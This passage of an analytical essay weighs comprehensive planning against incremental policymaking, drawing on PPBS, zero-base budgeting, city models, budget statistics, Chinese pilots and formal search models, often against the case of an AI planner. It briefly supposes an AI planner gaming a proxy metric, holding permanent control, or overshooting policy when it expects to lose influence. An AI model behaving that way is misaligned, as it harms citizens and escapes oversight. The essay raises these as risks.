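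In her published response, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that these problems are real but objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, for example, NASA's routines kept its staff from recognising that something was going wrong. In one study, untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a program that American courts use, and she concludes that neither people nor algorithms are adequate to the task. She regards the health algorithm as a reason to choose better measures and audit them. A formal system may also be easier to examine and challenge than an official's private judgement. She adds that Simon, whose work Jemielniak relies on, spent decades on AI research and never meant bounded rationality as a defence of human intuition against machines.

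Przegalinska is right about the comparison. The Ministry of Justice used a bad measure to decide what to pay its probation companies, and AI wasn't involved. Jemielniak's claim that AI can't ask whether a problem is correctly framed fits the scoring systems in his examples better than it fits today's language models, which will criticise a question's framing if asked. A superhuman planner would presumably be better at this, and might have spotted the problem with using cost to measure need.

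Even so, two of his objections may become more serious as the planner improves. One is that a planner may pursue a bad substitute for the real goal. A stronger planner finds more ways to raise the measured score without serving that goal. If an energy planner had to minimise the average length of power cuts per household, it might neglect remote villages, where long cuts hardly affect the average. A weaker planner might never find that option. The planner might understand that nobody wanted this, but that would help only if it aimed at what people wanted instead of at the number they had given it.

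The other is deference. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the staff who check its advice catch half of the errors, so 5 per cent get through. A better adviser is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, and the staff, who have almost always found it right, stop checking. The share of errors that get through falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but nobody catches any of those that remain. If they include the choice of route for a national grid, the country may have built much of the grid before anyone questions the route.

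## How comprehensive planning and trial and error have performed in government

Governments tried comprehensive planning long before AI could help them. Most of the well-studied attempts took place in the United States, and an early one involved a single department's budget.

### A department justifies everything it does

In the spring of 1962, the US Department of Agriculture tried to evaluate all its programmes at the same time, an approach budget specialists call zero-base budgeting. Normally an agency took last year's budget as given and argued over changes to it. This time, officials had to justify every programme from scratch, so that the department could find those that continued only through inertia or cost more than they were worth. Under the instructions, a long history would not be enough to justify a programme, and even a law requiring it might not be.

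Wildavsky and Arthur Hammann interviewed officials about the experiment for a 1965 article, *Comprehensive Versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture*. The reviews had taken a great deal of staff time, but the officials could name only a few small changes that followed, and they thought some of these would have happened anyway.

Part of the trouble was that officials had to ask whether their agencies should exist, and the question seemed unreal to them. Congress had ordered much of what the department did, so an agency gained little by asking it. Officials also had no common measure for comparing programs such as school lunches and soil conservation. Some still thought the exercise worthwhile, because newcomers had learned what the agencies did or because they believed a responsible department should budget this way.

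The study covers one department in one year and relies on officials' accounts of what changed. Wildavsky was already a leading defender of incremental budgeting, and the article had no similar department with an ordinary budget for comparison. An ordinary review might have changed just as little that year. Still, the case helps to separate the difficulty of analyzing programs from the legal limits on changing them. An AI could have read every review and estimated the benefits of school lunches and soil conservation, but the laws requiring both would have remained in force.

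### A planning system for the whole government

In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson announced a much larger effort, a planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) for the federal government. It required agencies to define their main objectives, analyse alternative ways of reaching them, and plan their spending over the long term as well as for a single year (Held, 1966, *PPBS comes to Washington*). This is close to the root method that Lindblom had said administrators could not follow.

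The Defense Department had introduced a system of this kind in 1961. Until then, the armed services had planned separately and looked only one year ahead. Under the new system, the department compared the main ways of carrying out each military mission and kept a five-year plan. According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a review by the office that audits the government for Congress, the system took several hundred analysts and more than ten years of development with contractors' help.

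The civilian agencies had less than six months to set up their programme structures. On 12 October 1965 the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget staff, sent instructions to 22 departments and agencies and encouraged 17 smaller ones to take part. Each had 10 days to name a responsible official, another 20 to choose tentative programme categories, and until 1 February 1966 to approve a final structure.

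The structure was supposed to sort everything an agency did by its purpose. In GAO's example, education would include secondary education, which would include vocational courses, which would include teachers, books and buildings. For each category, the agency wrote a memorandum that compared the costs and effectiveness of different approaches and recommended one. A second document set out the expected results over several years. Special studies examined particular questions. For example, an agency trying to prevent early deaths might compare seat-belt campaigns with cancer screening by cost per death prevented.

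But Congress still wanted the old budget, which sorted spending by different accounts. The Bureau told agencies at the outset that the new system would not change the form of their requests to Congress. The agencies so kept two sets of figures, and in July 1967 the Bureau ordered them to produce a "crosswalk" that reconciled one set with the other. A year later, the Bureau conceded in a commentary on its own instructions that using both systems was confusing and burdensome.

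In November 1966 Johnson complained that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system and were not using it for their main decisions. Agencies created almost 900 posts for it in the first two years. Even if all of these had gone to the 22 departments and agencies that had to take part, each would have had about 40 on average, while Defense had several hundred analysts. The Bureau also found that many of the memoranda contained no analysis of major alternatives, the central step of the method.

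### Why the system ended

In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Bureau, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the planning documents. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the political scientist Allen Schick blamed the system's hurried introduction across the whole government, the shortage of good analysts and data, weak leadership, and reformers who had little respect for the existing budget staff. But he thought the decisive failure was that the system never became part of the routines officials used to prepare and defend budgets. The analysts worked alongside that process and had little influence on it.

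Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, agrees about the separation and adds that the planners had often excluded the budget staff, sometimes hinting that they should stick to counting beans. So the planners lost the people who best understood how the government really allocated money.

Others thought that better management would not have saved the system. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, argues that it failed for precisely the reasons its early critics had predicted, and that its supporters were naive about politics. Some agencies warned Congress that analysis could not settle the choice between health and education, and others doubted that it could settle foreign policy at all. Members of Congress complained that they couldn't see the planning documents and that the results depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions.

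Some of the missing information was outside the agencies. The federal government increasingly paid for services through grants to other bodies and had only loose control over how they used the money. An auditor could therefore know exactly what a programme had cost but not what it had produced. Faster analysis in Washington would not have helped until someone made the recipients keep better records.

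Havens was less ready than Harlow to call the whole system a failure. He distinguished the administrative process, with its compulsory plans and memoranda, from the idea of comparing costs, benefits and alternatives before spending money. The process ended, but by his account budget officials had found the comparisons useful and kept making them as part of their normal work. He also saw traces of the system in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which required five-year projections of the effects of decisions. Havens knew the routines of the Bureau and its successor well after ten years there, though he also had reason to hope the effort had not been wasted. Harlow likewise thought the productive parts could be useful without the overall framework.

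This outcome fits the modest version of the argument for better analysis. Officials kept the comparisons that helped with particular decisions and stopped trying to fit all decisions into one scheme. But neither Havens nor GAO measured whether the surviving analysis led to better policies. GAO credits the system with increasing the amount and quality of programme evaluation, which is a benefit only if someone uses the evaluations.

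The Defense Department was still using its version in 1997, which shows that a large organisation can keep such a system going if it has enough analysts and one head with authority over all the parts. That doesn't mean the decisions were good, and the same department planned much of the American war in Vietnam while the system was new.

### Choosing objectives, then starting from zero

The next two presidents who tried to reform the whole budget each concentrated on one part of the root method. Richard Nixon concentrated on goals. In April 1973 he asked 21 agencies, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the budget, to propose the 10 or 15 most important things they would achieve in the coming year. One proposal, according to GAO, was "the abolition of crime in society". Others, such as finding a cure for cancer, could not be finished in a year or depended on people outside the agency's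 control. The scheme had little chance to develop because Nixon resigned in August 1974, but it showed that officials who must state a goal can choose one so broad that it rules nothing out.

Jimmy Carter attempted a zero-base budget for the whole government in 1977. Managers had to describe what their units could achieve at several funding levels, including one below the current budget. Senior officials were then to rank all the proposals, without treating past spending as a floor. Agencies had about six months to prepare.

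Many of them avoided the difficult part. Some never described a level below their current funding. Others took a percentage of it, usually between 75 and 90, without working out what the smaller sum would buy, so they were still starting from last year's budget. One study of several agencies found that fewer than half of the packages it examined contained any figures for results, workload or unit costs.

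*THE ROAD FROM ZBB* (1978) examined the first budget produced under zero-base budgeting. That budget projected a $40 billion rise in spending, all but $8 billion of it from inflation and workload increases that the government was already bound to pay for. The total was about what ordinary incremental budgeting would have produced. The article still calls the reform a remarkable success in one respect, because the entire bureaucracy adopted the new procedure quickly.

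That result could mean that a thorough review found little to change, or that officials filled in new forms and carried on as before. The shortage of figures in the packages makes the second explanation more likely. But four-fifths of the increase was fixed in advance, so even a perfect review could have changed only a small part of that year's growth. A larger change would have required new laws on pensions, health insurance and other commitments.

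### Computer models of cities

In the 1960s, several American cities and regions paid for large computer models of where people would live, work and travel. In principle, a planner could enter a new motorway or housing programme and see its predicted effects on every district.

The planner Douglass Lee reviewed these efforts in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973) and concluded that they had failed to meet their own goals. Lee listed seven faults, or "sins". The table describes each one and adds how more computing power would affect it.

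| Lee's fault | What was wrong | What more computing power changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | The model tried to reproduce a whole city and serve too many purposes at once | Little: it makes a larger attempt possible |
| Grossness | Results were too coarse for the decisions that officials faced | It allows finer detail, if the data exist |
| Hungriness | The model needed enormous amounts of data | It helps to process data, but not always to collect them |
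| Wrongheadedness | The equations did not behave as the builders said they did | It allows more tests, which people still have to run |
| Complicatedness | Too many parts affected one another for anyone to trace an error | Little, and it may encourage more parts |
| Mechanicalness | Rounding and the order of calculation affected results | A good deal |
| Expensiveness | A model could cost more than its results were worth | A good deal, except for the cost of data |

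Simple arithmetic illustrates two of these faults. A model that divides a region into 200 zones has 40,000 possible flows of commuters from one zone to another. If it distinguishes ten kinds of household, it has 400,000. A survey of 20,000 households would provide no data on most of these, so the builders must fill the gaps with assumptions. Complicatedness lets errors compound. If a traffic forecast multiplies five estimates together and each is 10 per cent too high, the forecast is about 61 per cent too high, because 1.1⁵ is roughly 1.61.

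Lee still wanted planners to use models, and recommended that they start from a particular policy problem and build a model simple enough for its users to understand and question. This resembles Lindblom's advice to leave things out deliberately, though it doesn't require the policy itself to be small.

When Lee returned to the subject in 1994, computers had become far cheaper and researchers had kept building urban models. Lee still thought the models had contributed little to planning, partly because outsiders could not see how they produced their results.

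In both articles, Lee assessed existing projects as a critic and didn't compare a city that used a model with one that didn't. The articles are also harsher than later practice would justify. American regions now routinely use computer models to forecast traffic, and many have added models of land use. These models serve narrower purposes than the early ones and draw on decades of travel surveys. An AI could improve them by finding errors in the code and combining more sources of data. Whether it could make a model of a whole city trustworthy depends more on how predictable people's reactions are.

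### Simple rules that fit agency budgets

The failure of the grand reforms is consistent with Lindblom's claim that governments change policy in small steps, but it isn't direct evidence for it. Researchers can test the claim with budgets, because budgets record thousands of decisions in a common unit.

Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Wildavsky did this in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), with figures for 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. They tried several simple rules for how much an agency asks for and how much Congress gives it. The plainest version was

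request this year = *b* × last year's appropriation + a random error

appropriation this year = *a* × this year's request + a random error

If *b* is 1.10, the agency usually asks for 10 per cent more than it got last year. If *a* is 0.95, Congress usually grants 95 per cent of the request. The two multiply to 1.045, so the budget grows by about 4.5 per cent a year, or about 55 per cent over ten years. For most of the agencies, rules like these fitted the figures very closely. The multipliers sometimes shifted, for example after a change of government, and then settled at new values.

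When budgets grow over time, a rule can fit them closely and still predict the annual changes poorly. If a budget rises steadily from 100 to 300 over 17 years, a rule whose forecasts are typically wrong by 15 still accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation, because the budget varies so much over the whole period. Yet the average annual increase is only 12.5, so the typical error is larger than the change the rule is supposed to explain.

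An agency's total budget can also hide large changes within it. In a 1973 article, Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp found that funding for individual programmes at the Atomic Energy Commission had risen and fallen sharply while the total looked stable. An agency that closes one laboratory and opens another of the same size has made two large decisions without changing its total budget.

Even a perfectly steady budget would not show how officials had reached it. A planner might have studied every alternative and concluded that 4.5 per cent was right. In Lindblom's later terms, the equations describe incremental politics but do not show whether anyone practised incremental analysis.

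### Many tiny changes and a few huge ones

Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues collected data on budget changes in several Western democracies for *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). They studied the entire distribution of annual percentage changes, whereas the earlier study had looked for a typical rule.

If each change in a budget were the sum of many small, independent pressures, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Most would be moderate, and very large ones would almost never occur. The actual figures bunched far more tightly around small changes, but they also included many more huge ones. Jones and colleagues found that the tails followed a power law:

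share of changes larger than *x* = *C* · *x*^(−α)

A smaller α means that huge changes are more common. A hypothetical example shows how much the power law differs from a bell curve. Suppose that under both, 10 per cent of budget lines grow by more than 20 per cent in a year, that α is 2 for the power law, and that the bell curve is centred on no change.

| Growth in one year | Share under the bell curve | Share under the power law |
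|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | 10% | 10% |
| More than 40% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| More than 100% | Less than one in ten billion | 0.4% |

In a government with 1,000 budget lines, about four would more than double in a typical year if budget changes followed the power law, whereas such large increases would practically never happen if they followed the bell curve.

The same general pattern appeared in presidential and parliamentary systems, and in national and local government. In most systems, extreme increases and extreme cuts were not equally common. Local budgets had fewer extreme changes than national ones, and differences between countries corresponded to differences in their formal institutions.

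One explanation, which Jones and Baumgartner had developed in earlier work, is that officials can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most programmes nearly unchanged even when conditions are shifting. Political institutions add delay because many people can block a change. Pressure builds up until a scandal, a disaster or an election forces the subject onto the agenda, and the government then quickly makes changes it had put off for years.

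This counts against a purely incremental description of government. Lindblom was right about most years, but a theory that covers only small steps leaves out some of the decisions that most affect where the money goes. But part of the pattern may come from bookkeeping. A new programme that grows from $1 million to $3 million counts as a rise of 200 per cent, and moving an activity from one account to another can look like a large cut in the first and a large increase in the second. Researchers try to correct for changes in definition, but small budget lines will always produce some large percentage changes.

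The distribution of budget changes doesn't show which method works better. A budget may double in a year because of years of careful analysis or because of panic after a flood, and the new budget may also be the right size for a policy with one of Schulman's thresholds. A change of 1 per cent may be a sensible correction, or it may mean that nobody reviewed the spending. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about what the spending achieved, which the budget doesn't contain.

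The extremes also remain when a government needs less agreement from others. Brazil's authoritarian government of 1964 to 1985 made more very small changes to spending, and more very large ones, than the elected governments of 1995 to 2010. This comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two periods also differed in inflation and much else. But rulers who face little opposition may also hear less about problems until they are severe, as Popper warned of his benevolent dictator.

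### Organisations that plan tend to do better

The evidence most favourable to planning concerns single organisations. Bert George, Richard Walker and Joost Monster combined 87 correlations from 31 studies in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (2019). They found a moderate positive relationship between strategic planning and performance, in both the public and private sectors and both inside and outside the United States. The relationship was strongest when studies measured formal planning, and when they measured performance as effectiveness, meaning how far an organisation achieved its goals.

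This is hard to reconcile with Wildavsky's claim that planning has failed everywhere. If formal plans were only paperwork, organisations that made them should do no better than others, and perhaps a little worse.

But the planning in these studies is much less comprehensive than Lindblom's root method. An organisation typically sets out its purpose, examines its own strengths and its surroundings, chooses some goals, and checks its progress towards them. A hospital that does this has not ranked every value that health care touches or examined all possible ways of running a hospital. It may well revise the plan each year as results come in, and Wildavsky would have said that this was no longer planning. The finding therefore supports having goals and a written plan, but provides little evidence for or against analysing everything first.

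The direction of causation is also uncertain. A well-run hospital with money to spare can afford a planning office, so good performance may lead to planning as well as result from it. In some of these studies, the same manager reports both how much the organisation plans and how well it performs, and a satisfied manager may rate both highly. Studies that find no relationship may also be less likely to be published. These problems don't overturn the finding, but they are reasons to treat the size of the effect cautiously.

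Measuring success by goals can also favour organisations with formal plans. They have written their goals down and have probably chosen some that they expect to reach, while an organisation without a plan may do equally useful work that no target describes. Wildavsky met this difficulty with the two countries that aimed for 10 and 4 per cent growth.

### What China learned from its trials

The largest systematic test of trial and error in government has been in China. Since 1980 the central government has often tried a policy in some provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang compiled a record of 633 such experiments for *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). The experiments closely fit what incrementalists recommend, because they were limited, officials could watch the results, and the government could drop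 whatever did not work.

Wang and Yang found that the trials gave misleading results for two reasons. First, more than 80 per cent took place in areas that were more economically developed than the rest of the country. Much of this bias arose because officials at different levels of government did not all gain from a representative test. Second, local politicians who hoped for promotion put extra resources into making their trials succeed, and the rest of the country could not count on the same effort when the policy was extended nationwide.

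A hypothetical training scheme raises incomes by 10 per cent in rich counties but only 2 per cent in poor ones. Half of all counties are rich, so the average effect nationwide is 6 per cent. If 80 per cent of the trials are in rich counties, the average effect in the trials is 8.4 per cent. If ambitious officials also spend enough extra to add 3 percentage points in every trial, that average rises to 11.4 per cent, nearly twice the effect the country will get.

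The central government could have corrected for some of this, but Wang and Yang found that it did not fully do so, and the errors carried over into national policy. Goodin and Waldner had raised the problem of ambiguous results, whereas these results looked clear but were misleading.

Better analysis would fix part of the problem. An AI with records from even a few poor counties could estimate the two effects separately and weight them correctly. It could also recommend choosing the sites by lottery, though that doesn't require great intelligence. Extra effort is harder to allow for, since an official who wants a trial to look good has no reason to record all the help it received. Officials would also have to accept the lottery, including those whose careers had benefited from choosing the sites.

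The study shows that small steps do not correct mistakes automatically. The people who run a trial also have to want the truth, or at least be unable to hide it. The study does not show that China would have done better without its experiments. A government that introduced the same policies everywhere at once would have had no early warning, and some of the 633 trials presumably stopped bad ideas from spreading.

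### What nobody has compared

None of these studies compared comprehensive planning with trial and error on the same problem, and hardly any other studies do. Wildavsky and Hammann had no department with an ordinary budget for comparison. The budget studies measured the size of changes, not their results. George and colleagues compared more planning with less, and Wang and Yang compared trial sites with the rest of the country.

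It would be hard to compare the two methods directly. Suppose that careful planning would reduce homelessness in 60 per cent of towns and small repeated trials in 45 per cent. Researchers would need about 170 towns for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. They would also have to assign the methods at random and keep each town to its method for years, even though sensible mayors combine the two by adjusting their plans and thinking ahead about their trials.

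Comparing how past plans and past small steps turned out can't show which method is better. Governments are more likely to draw up a grand plan when a problem is large, urgent and poorly understood, such as urban decay, and to adjust by small steps when things are going tolerably well. Plans would then fail more often even if planning were the better method for every problem, just as hospitals have higher death rates than hotels because the people in them are sicker.

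The failures that do exist have at least three possible causes, and a more capable planner would not be equally able to fix them all. The analysis may have been weak, as it was in the city models and in the memoranda that compared no alternatives. The planners may have lacked authority, like the Agriculture officials who could not repeal a statute, or the federal officials in Oakland, California, whose jobs programme had money but stalled because they could not get other people's agreement. Or the goals may have been bad, as with the agency that proposed to abolish crime. Superhuman analysis is a remedy for the first cause. It does not address the second, because it gives a planner no new authority, but it may help with the third by showing people what their stated goals would lead to.

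PPBS had all three problems at once. Its agencies had too few analysts, Congress worked from a different budget, and nobody had settled how much health was worth relative to education. We therefore can't infer from its end in 1971 how a system with excellent analysis and the same politics would have fared, and the federal government has never run such a system.

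## What models and experiments say about searching near the status quo

There are almost no direct historical comparisons of planning with trial and error, so some researchers have studied small steps in mathematical models and laboratory games. A model can establish what follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether a real ministry resembles the model.

### A search that stops too soon

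Computer scientists call Lindblom's way of choosing options "local search". The simplest version starts from the present policy and compares it with its immediate neighbours. If any are better, it moves to the best of them and repeats. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose a city can set its bus subsidy at seven levels, with these results:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
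| Value | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

A one-step searcher that starts at setting 1 moves to setting 2 and then to setting 3, where it stops with a value of 6. A searcher that looks three settings ahead also reaches setting 3, but from there it sees the 7 at setting 6, moves to it, and goes on to the 9. A searcher that looks two settings ahead would stop at setting 3, because it would see only the 4 and the 2.

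The starting point also matters. One-step searches that begin at settings 1 to 4 all end with a result of 6, while those that begin at higher settings end with 9. Programmers often run a search from several random starting points and keep the best result. In this example, searching from two random starting points would find the 9 about two times in three. A government has only one status quo to start from, although a country whose cities have very different policies comes closer to having several.

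Nobody has tried setting 6, so the longer look also requires a sound estimate of how well it would work, based on experience with settings 1 to 3. The city stays where it is if that estimate is too low, and it jumps to something worse if its estimate for some poor option is too high.

Even a perfect estimate might not get the city to the 9. If the council will change the subsidy by only one setting a year, the city has to spend a year at 4 and another at 2, and its running total won't pass that of a city that stays at 6 until the fifth year. A mayor with a four-year term could know all this and still lose the election. Better analysis can replace what Lindblom called incremental analysis, but the city would still have to go through the bad years if its politics remained incremental.

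### Repeated attempts and several decision makers

Bendor (1995) turned Lindblom's argument into a formal model in *A Model of Muddling Through* because the informal debate had become "frustratingly inconclusive". In each period, policymakers choose between the status quo and one alternative that arrives from outside. They never see the whole list of options, so they have bounded rationality in Simon's sense.

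Under certain conditions, the model supports two of Lindblom's less controversial claims, that officials do better when they attack the same problem repeatedly and when several decision makers work on it. This is probably because more attempts give more chances to find an improvement. If each new proposal has a 20 per cent chance of improving on present policy, and officials recognise improvements, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one in ten attempts. Three offices that work independently, each trying one proposal, have a 49 per cent chance of finding one in a single period.

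But Bendor found that both claims hold only if different policy areas do not conflict, or conflict in certain ways, and that they fail under other realistic kinds of conflict. Suppose a transport ministry and a housing ministry each make changes that advance their own goals by 3 points but set back the other's by 4. After ten changes by each, both ministries are 10 points worse off, although every change helped the ministry that made it. If they made changes more often, both would lose ground faster.

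An AI that could trace effects across both areas might spot this after the first round. It would still need one of the ministries to agree to give something up, or a minister with authority over both to require it.

### When distant proposals are the better bet

Bendor's more damaging result concerns Lindblom's best-known claim, that officials should search close to present policy. In many plausible settings, the advantage of doing so disappears.

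One way this can happen depends on how well officials judge proposals before adopting them. Suppose that half of all nearby proposals improve matters by 1 and half make them worse by 1, and that officials can always tell which is which. They reject the bad ones, so they gain 0.5 per proposal on average. Distant proposals are riskier: half improve matters by 10 and half make them worse by 14. Adopting them at random would be foolish. If officials judge a distant proposal correctly with probability *q*, however, their average gain per proposal is

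½ · *q* · 10 − ½ · (1 − *q*) · 14 = 12*q* − 7

| Chance of judging a distant proposal correctly | Average gain per distant proposal |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.8 |

Proposals far from the status quo become the better choice once officials judge proposals correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Officials who can reject proposals benefit from a wide range of them, because they keep the good ones and lose little from the bad ones.

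The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is directly relevant to AI. Lindblom's advice suits an official who can hardly tell a good radical proposal from a bad one, but an analyst, human or AI, who judged untried policies well would have much less reason to follow it.

### How large the first step should be

Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, used a different model and was similarly critical of small steps. In the model, policies lie along a line, and voters know the result of only the status quo. They know roughly which direction improves matters and by how much on average, but the actual results wander unpredictably around that trend. Voters are therefore less certain about policies further from the status quo, as Lindblom had argued.

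Let *g* be the gap between the present result and the one voters want, *μ* the average improvement per unit of policy change, and *σ*² the uncertainty that each unit adds. Voters dislike a gap in proportion to its square. If they move policy by a distance *d*, their expected loss is

(*g* − *μd*)² + *σ*²*d*

The loss is smallest when *d* = *g*/*μ* − *σ*²/(2*μ*²), or at zero if that number is negative. With a gap of 10 and an average improvement of 1 per unit, the best first step depends on uncertainty as follows:

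| Uncertainty per unit (*σ*²) | Best first step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 |
| 20 or more | 0 |

Risk rises with distance from the status quo in every row, but the best step sometimes covers nearly the full distance. Lindblom's premise about uncertainty is therefore compatible with large changes.

In Callander's model, large steps also tend to come early. Voters keep moving in one direction until they have results on both sides of what they want, and then try policies in between. These later changes are smaller and safer because the known results narrow the range of likely outcomes. This is the opposite of the common advice to learn about a problem through small changes before attempting a big one. Callander gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which targeted growth in the money supply from October 1979 to October 1982. The results were mixed, but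 the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that the experiment taught so much because it was so radical.

The search can also get stuck at a bad policy. Suppose the gap is 5, *μ* is 1 and *σ*² is 4. Voters move 3 units and expect the gap to shrink to 2, but it grows to 8. The best untried policy is now 6 units further on, with an expected loss of 28. The old policy has a loss of 25, so voters go back to it and stay there. Bad luck on this scale would occur about once in fifteen such attempts.

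Policy gets stuck in this model partly because voters care only about the next term. A more patient planner might take a second gamble after the first failed, since it could return to the old policy if the second failed too. An AI that kept the same goal for decades could have this advantage, but only if voters allowed it to experiment with their country's policies.

The model makes bold steps look easier than they often are, because it assumes that everyone sees the exact result of a policy after one period and that the policy can be reversed without loss. But a city cannot easily restore a neighbourhood it has demolished, and a ministry cannot quickly see the full effect of a pesticide that takes ten years to reach the wells.

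### Two players who adjust without seeing each other

Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, used a laboratory game rather than equations. They thought writers on incrementalism had left "limited information" and "complexity" too vague to support clear conclusions. Their participants played a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lindblom had used a similar situation as an example in his 1965 book.

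Each player could learn about the other's decisions only from the history of their interaction. The experimenters separately varied how risky it was to choose badly and how uncertain a move was because its result depended on the other player. Lindblom had used the word "complex" to cover both.

An invented example shows why this setting is hard for anyone who learns from small changes. Two firms have no production costs and sell at a price equal to 120 minus their total output. If each produces 30 units, each earns 1,800. If one firm raises its output to 31 while the other stays at 30, it earns 1,829, so the step looks like a success. The other firm then gains by doing the same. If they keep taking turns, both end at 40 units and each earns only 1,600.

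If the two firms happen to change output together, they learn the opposite, that cutting production raises profit. When both cut from 40 to 39, each earns 1,638, and further joint cuts take them back to 1,800. If only one firm had made that first cut, its profit would have fallen. Neither firm can tell from its own profits whether the other is changing output at the same time.

A government agency that adjusts its policy while other agencies adjust theirs has the same difficulty. More computing power helps it interpret the record, but the record doesn't include the other agencies' next moves. Mutual adjustment can also work well for the parties who adjust and badly for everyone else. When the firms earn the higher profit, their customers pay 60 per unit instead of 40.

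### A rough map of the whole

The long-sighted searcher in the bus example needed a good estimate of one setting, but much cruder knowledge may be enough. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, used computer simulations to combine searching by experience with searching by a decision maker's mental map of which actions lead to which results.

The map was deliberately crude and represented only a few of the simulated problem's many dimensions. It was still a powerful guide to where the search should begin.

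The seven bus subsidies show how this can work. Suppose an analyst knows only that settings 1 to 4 have an average score of 4.5 and settings 5 to 7 an average of 6, and so starts in the second group. Even from setting 5, the worst of all, a one-step search then leads to a setting that scores 7 and on to one that scores 9. The averages were too coarse for choosing a policy but good enough for choosing where to search, much like the wide-angle camera in Etzioni's mixed scanning.

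A crude map can also lead an analyst to search in the wrong place. If setting 6 were worth 1 instead of 7, the second group would average 4. The analyst would start in the first group, reach a setting worth 6, and never find the one worth 9. Experience can correct a map, but only in the areas someone has searched.

So an AI could gain from better analysis without forecasting every policy accurately. It could use a fairly rough model to pick a promising region, then use trials to work out the details. This combination requires much less of a planner than the root method does, and it can still produce a large change at the start.

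### The cost of accumulated changes

In these searches, each policy completely replaces the one before, whereas real governments usually add new rules to old ones. Kawai, Lang and Li (2018), in *Political Kludges*, model what happens when governments do this for a long time. A kludge is a patch that offsets the effect of an old rule without removing it.

In the model, control passes at random between two rival parties, and each rule pushes policy towards one party or the other. Policy's position is the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of rule, and its complexity is the total number of rules. Both parties dislike complexity, but each wants to move the position towards its own ideal. They can change only a limited amount at a time. Because rules depend on one another, deleting some removes both kinds in proportion to their numbers.

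Suppose a policy has 60 left-wing rules and 40 right-wing ones, so it leans left by 20 and has a complexity of 100. The right-wing party now has time to make ten changes.

| What the party does | Left-wing rules | Right-wing rules | Lean to the left | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Adds 10 right-wing rules | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Deletes 10 rules | 54 | 36 | 18 | 90 |

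Adding rules moves policy five times as far as deleting them, so a party that cares enough about direction adds rules. Later the other party does the same. Both would prefer 20 left-wing rules alone to the original 100, because the policy position would be identical and the law much simpler, but neither has a reason to spend its time in office making that change.

Simple policies stay simple in this model, while complicated ones may grow without limit. When the parties are equally strong and both care a lot about direction, unlimited growth is possible only if

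(distance between the parties' ideals) ÷ (changes a party can make per year) > average years in control

A party may need longer to move policy from its rival's ideal to its own than it can expect to stay in power. Polarisation, frequent changes of government and procedural hurdles all make this more likely. Kawai and colleagues think this describes the United States. Its tax code has more than four million words, and the tax authority put the cost of complying with it at over $168 billion in 2010. They also cite the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which filled gaps in the existing mix of private and public health insurance because a complete overhaul was politically impossible.

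With only one party, kludges would not persist. An AI with a single goal might be in that position, but only if it stayed in control permanently. Kawai and colleagues acknowledge that a planner who cared about simplicity would favour autocracies over democracies, though they call this a crude statement of their result. Competition between parties makes policy more complicated, but it also keeps policy moderate.

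Patience can also make outcomes worse, because parties that look ahead may push policy past the point they prefer so that their opponents have further to bring it back. An AI that expected to lose influence later would have the same incentive to overshoot.

Superhuman analysis could ease part of the problem. Parties delete rules clumsily partly because they don't know how the rules depend on each other. An AI that mapped these dependencies might find ten left-wing rules that the government could remove without disturbing the rest. Policy would then lean left by only 10, as it does when the party adds rules, and its complexity would fall to 90. Groups that benefit from the ten rules would still fight to keep them.

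Research on actual laws supports the general picture of growth. Adam, Hurka and colleagues note in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that developed democracies had few environmental policies in the 1960s and now have many. They find accumulation even in social policy, where governments have been under constant pressure to cut. Goltings (2026) reports in *When policies pile up* that a project led by Christoph Knill, one of the book's authors, found the same trend across 25 countries.

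Each new programme may make sense alone, but it also needs staff to run it. If a government starts with enough staff for its 100 programmes, then adds four programmes a year but staff for only two, after twenty years it has 180 programmes and staff for 140. Knill's team found new policies better matched to administrative capacity in Scandinavia than in Italy or France. Overload was worse where the people who wrote policies were more separate from those who carried them out.

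A growing stock of policies exposes a gap in Lindblom's method. An official who compares each new step only with the present position never has to consider what all the steps together cost to run. The growth doesn't prove that small steps are to blame, since large reforms also add rules, and citizens may want the protections those rules bring.

### Small steps in computer science

Bendor found that Lindblom's strategy has not lasted as a whole, but parts of it have, and computer scientists still use them. *Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015), a profile for Stanford's business school, reports that Bendor would use a toolkit instead of a single strategy. Problem solvers can search nearby, work in repeated rounds and involve several minds, but they can also divide up a problem, copy what has worked elsewhere, and combine ideas from different fields.

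His hypothetical example is a hospital whose patients miss appointments. One group discovers that a reminder 24 hours ahead works better than one 72 hours ahead, a typical small step. Another finds that many patients have nobody to look after their children, so the hospital borrows an idea from exercise clubs and opens a drop-in nursery. Lindblom's official, comparing slightly different reminder schedules, would probably not have thought of the nursery.

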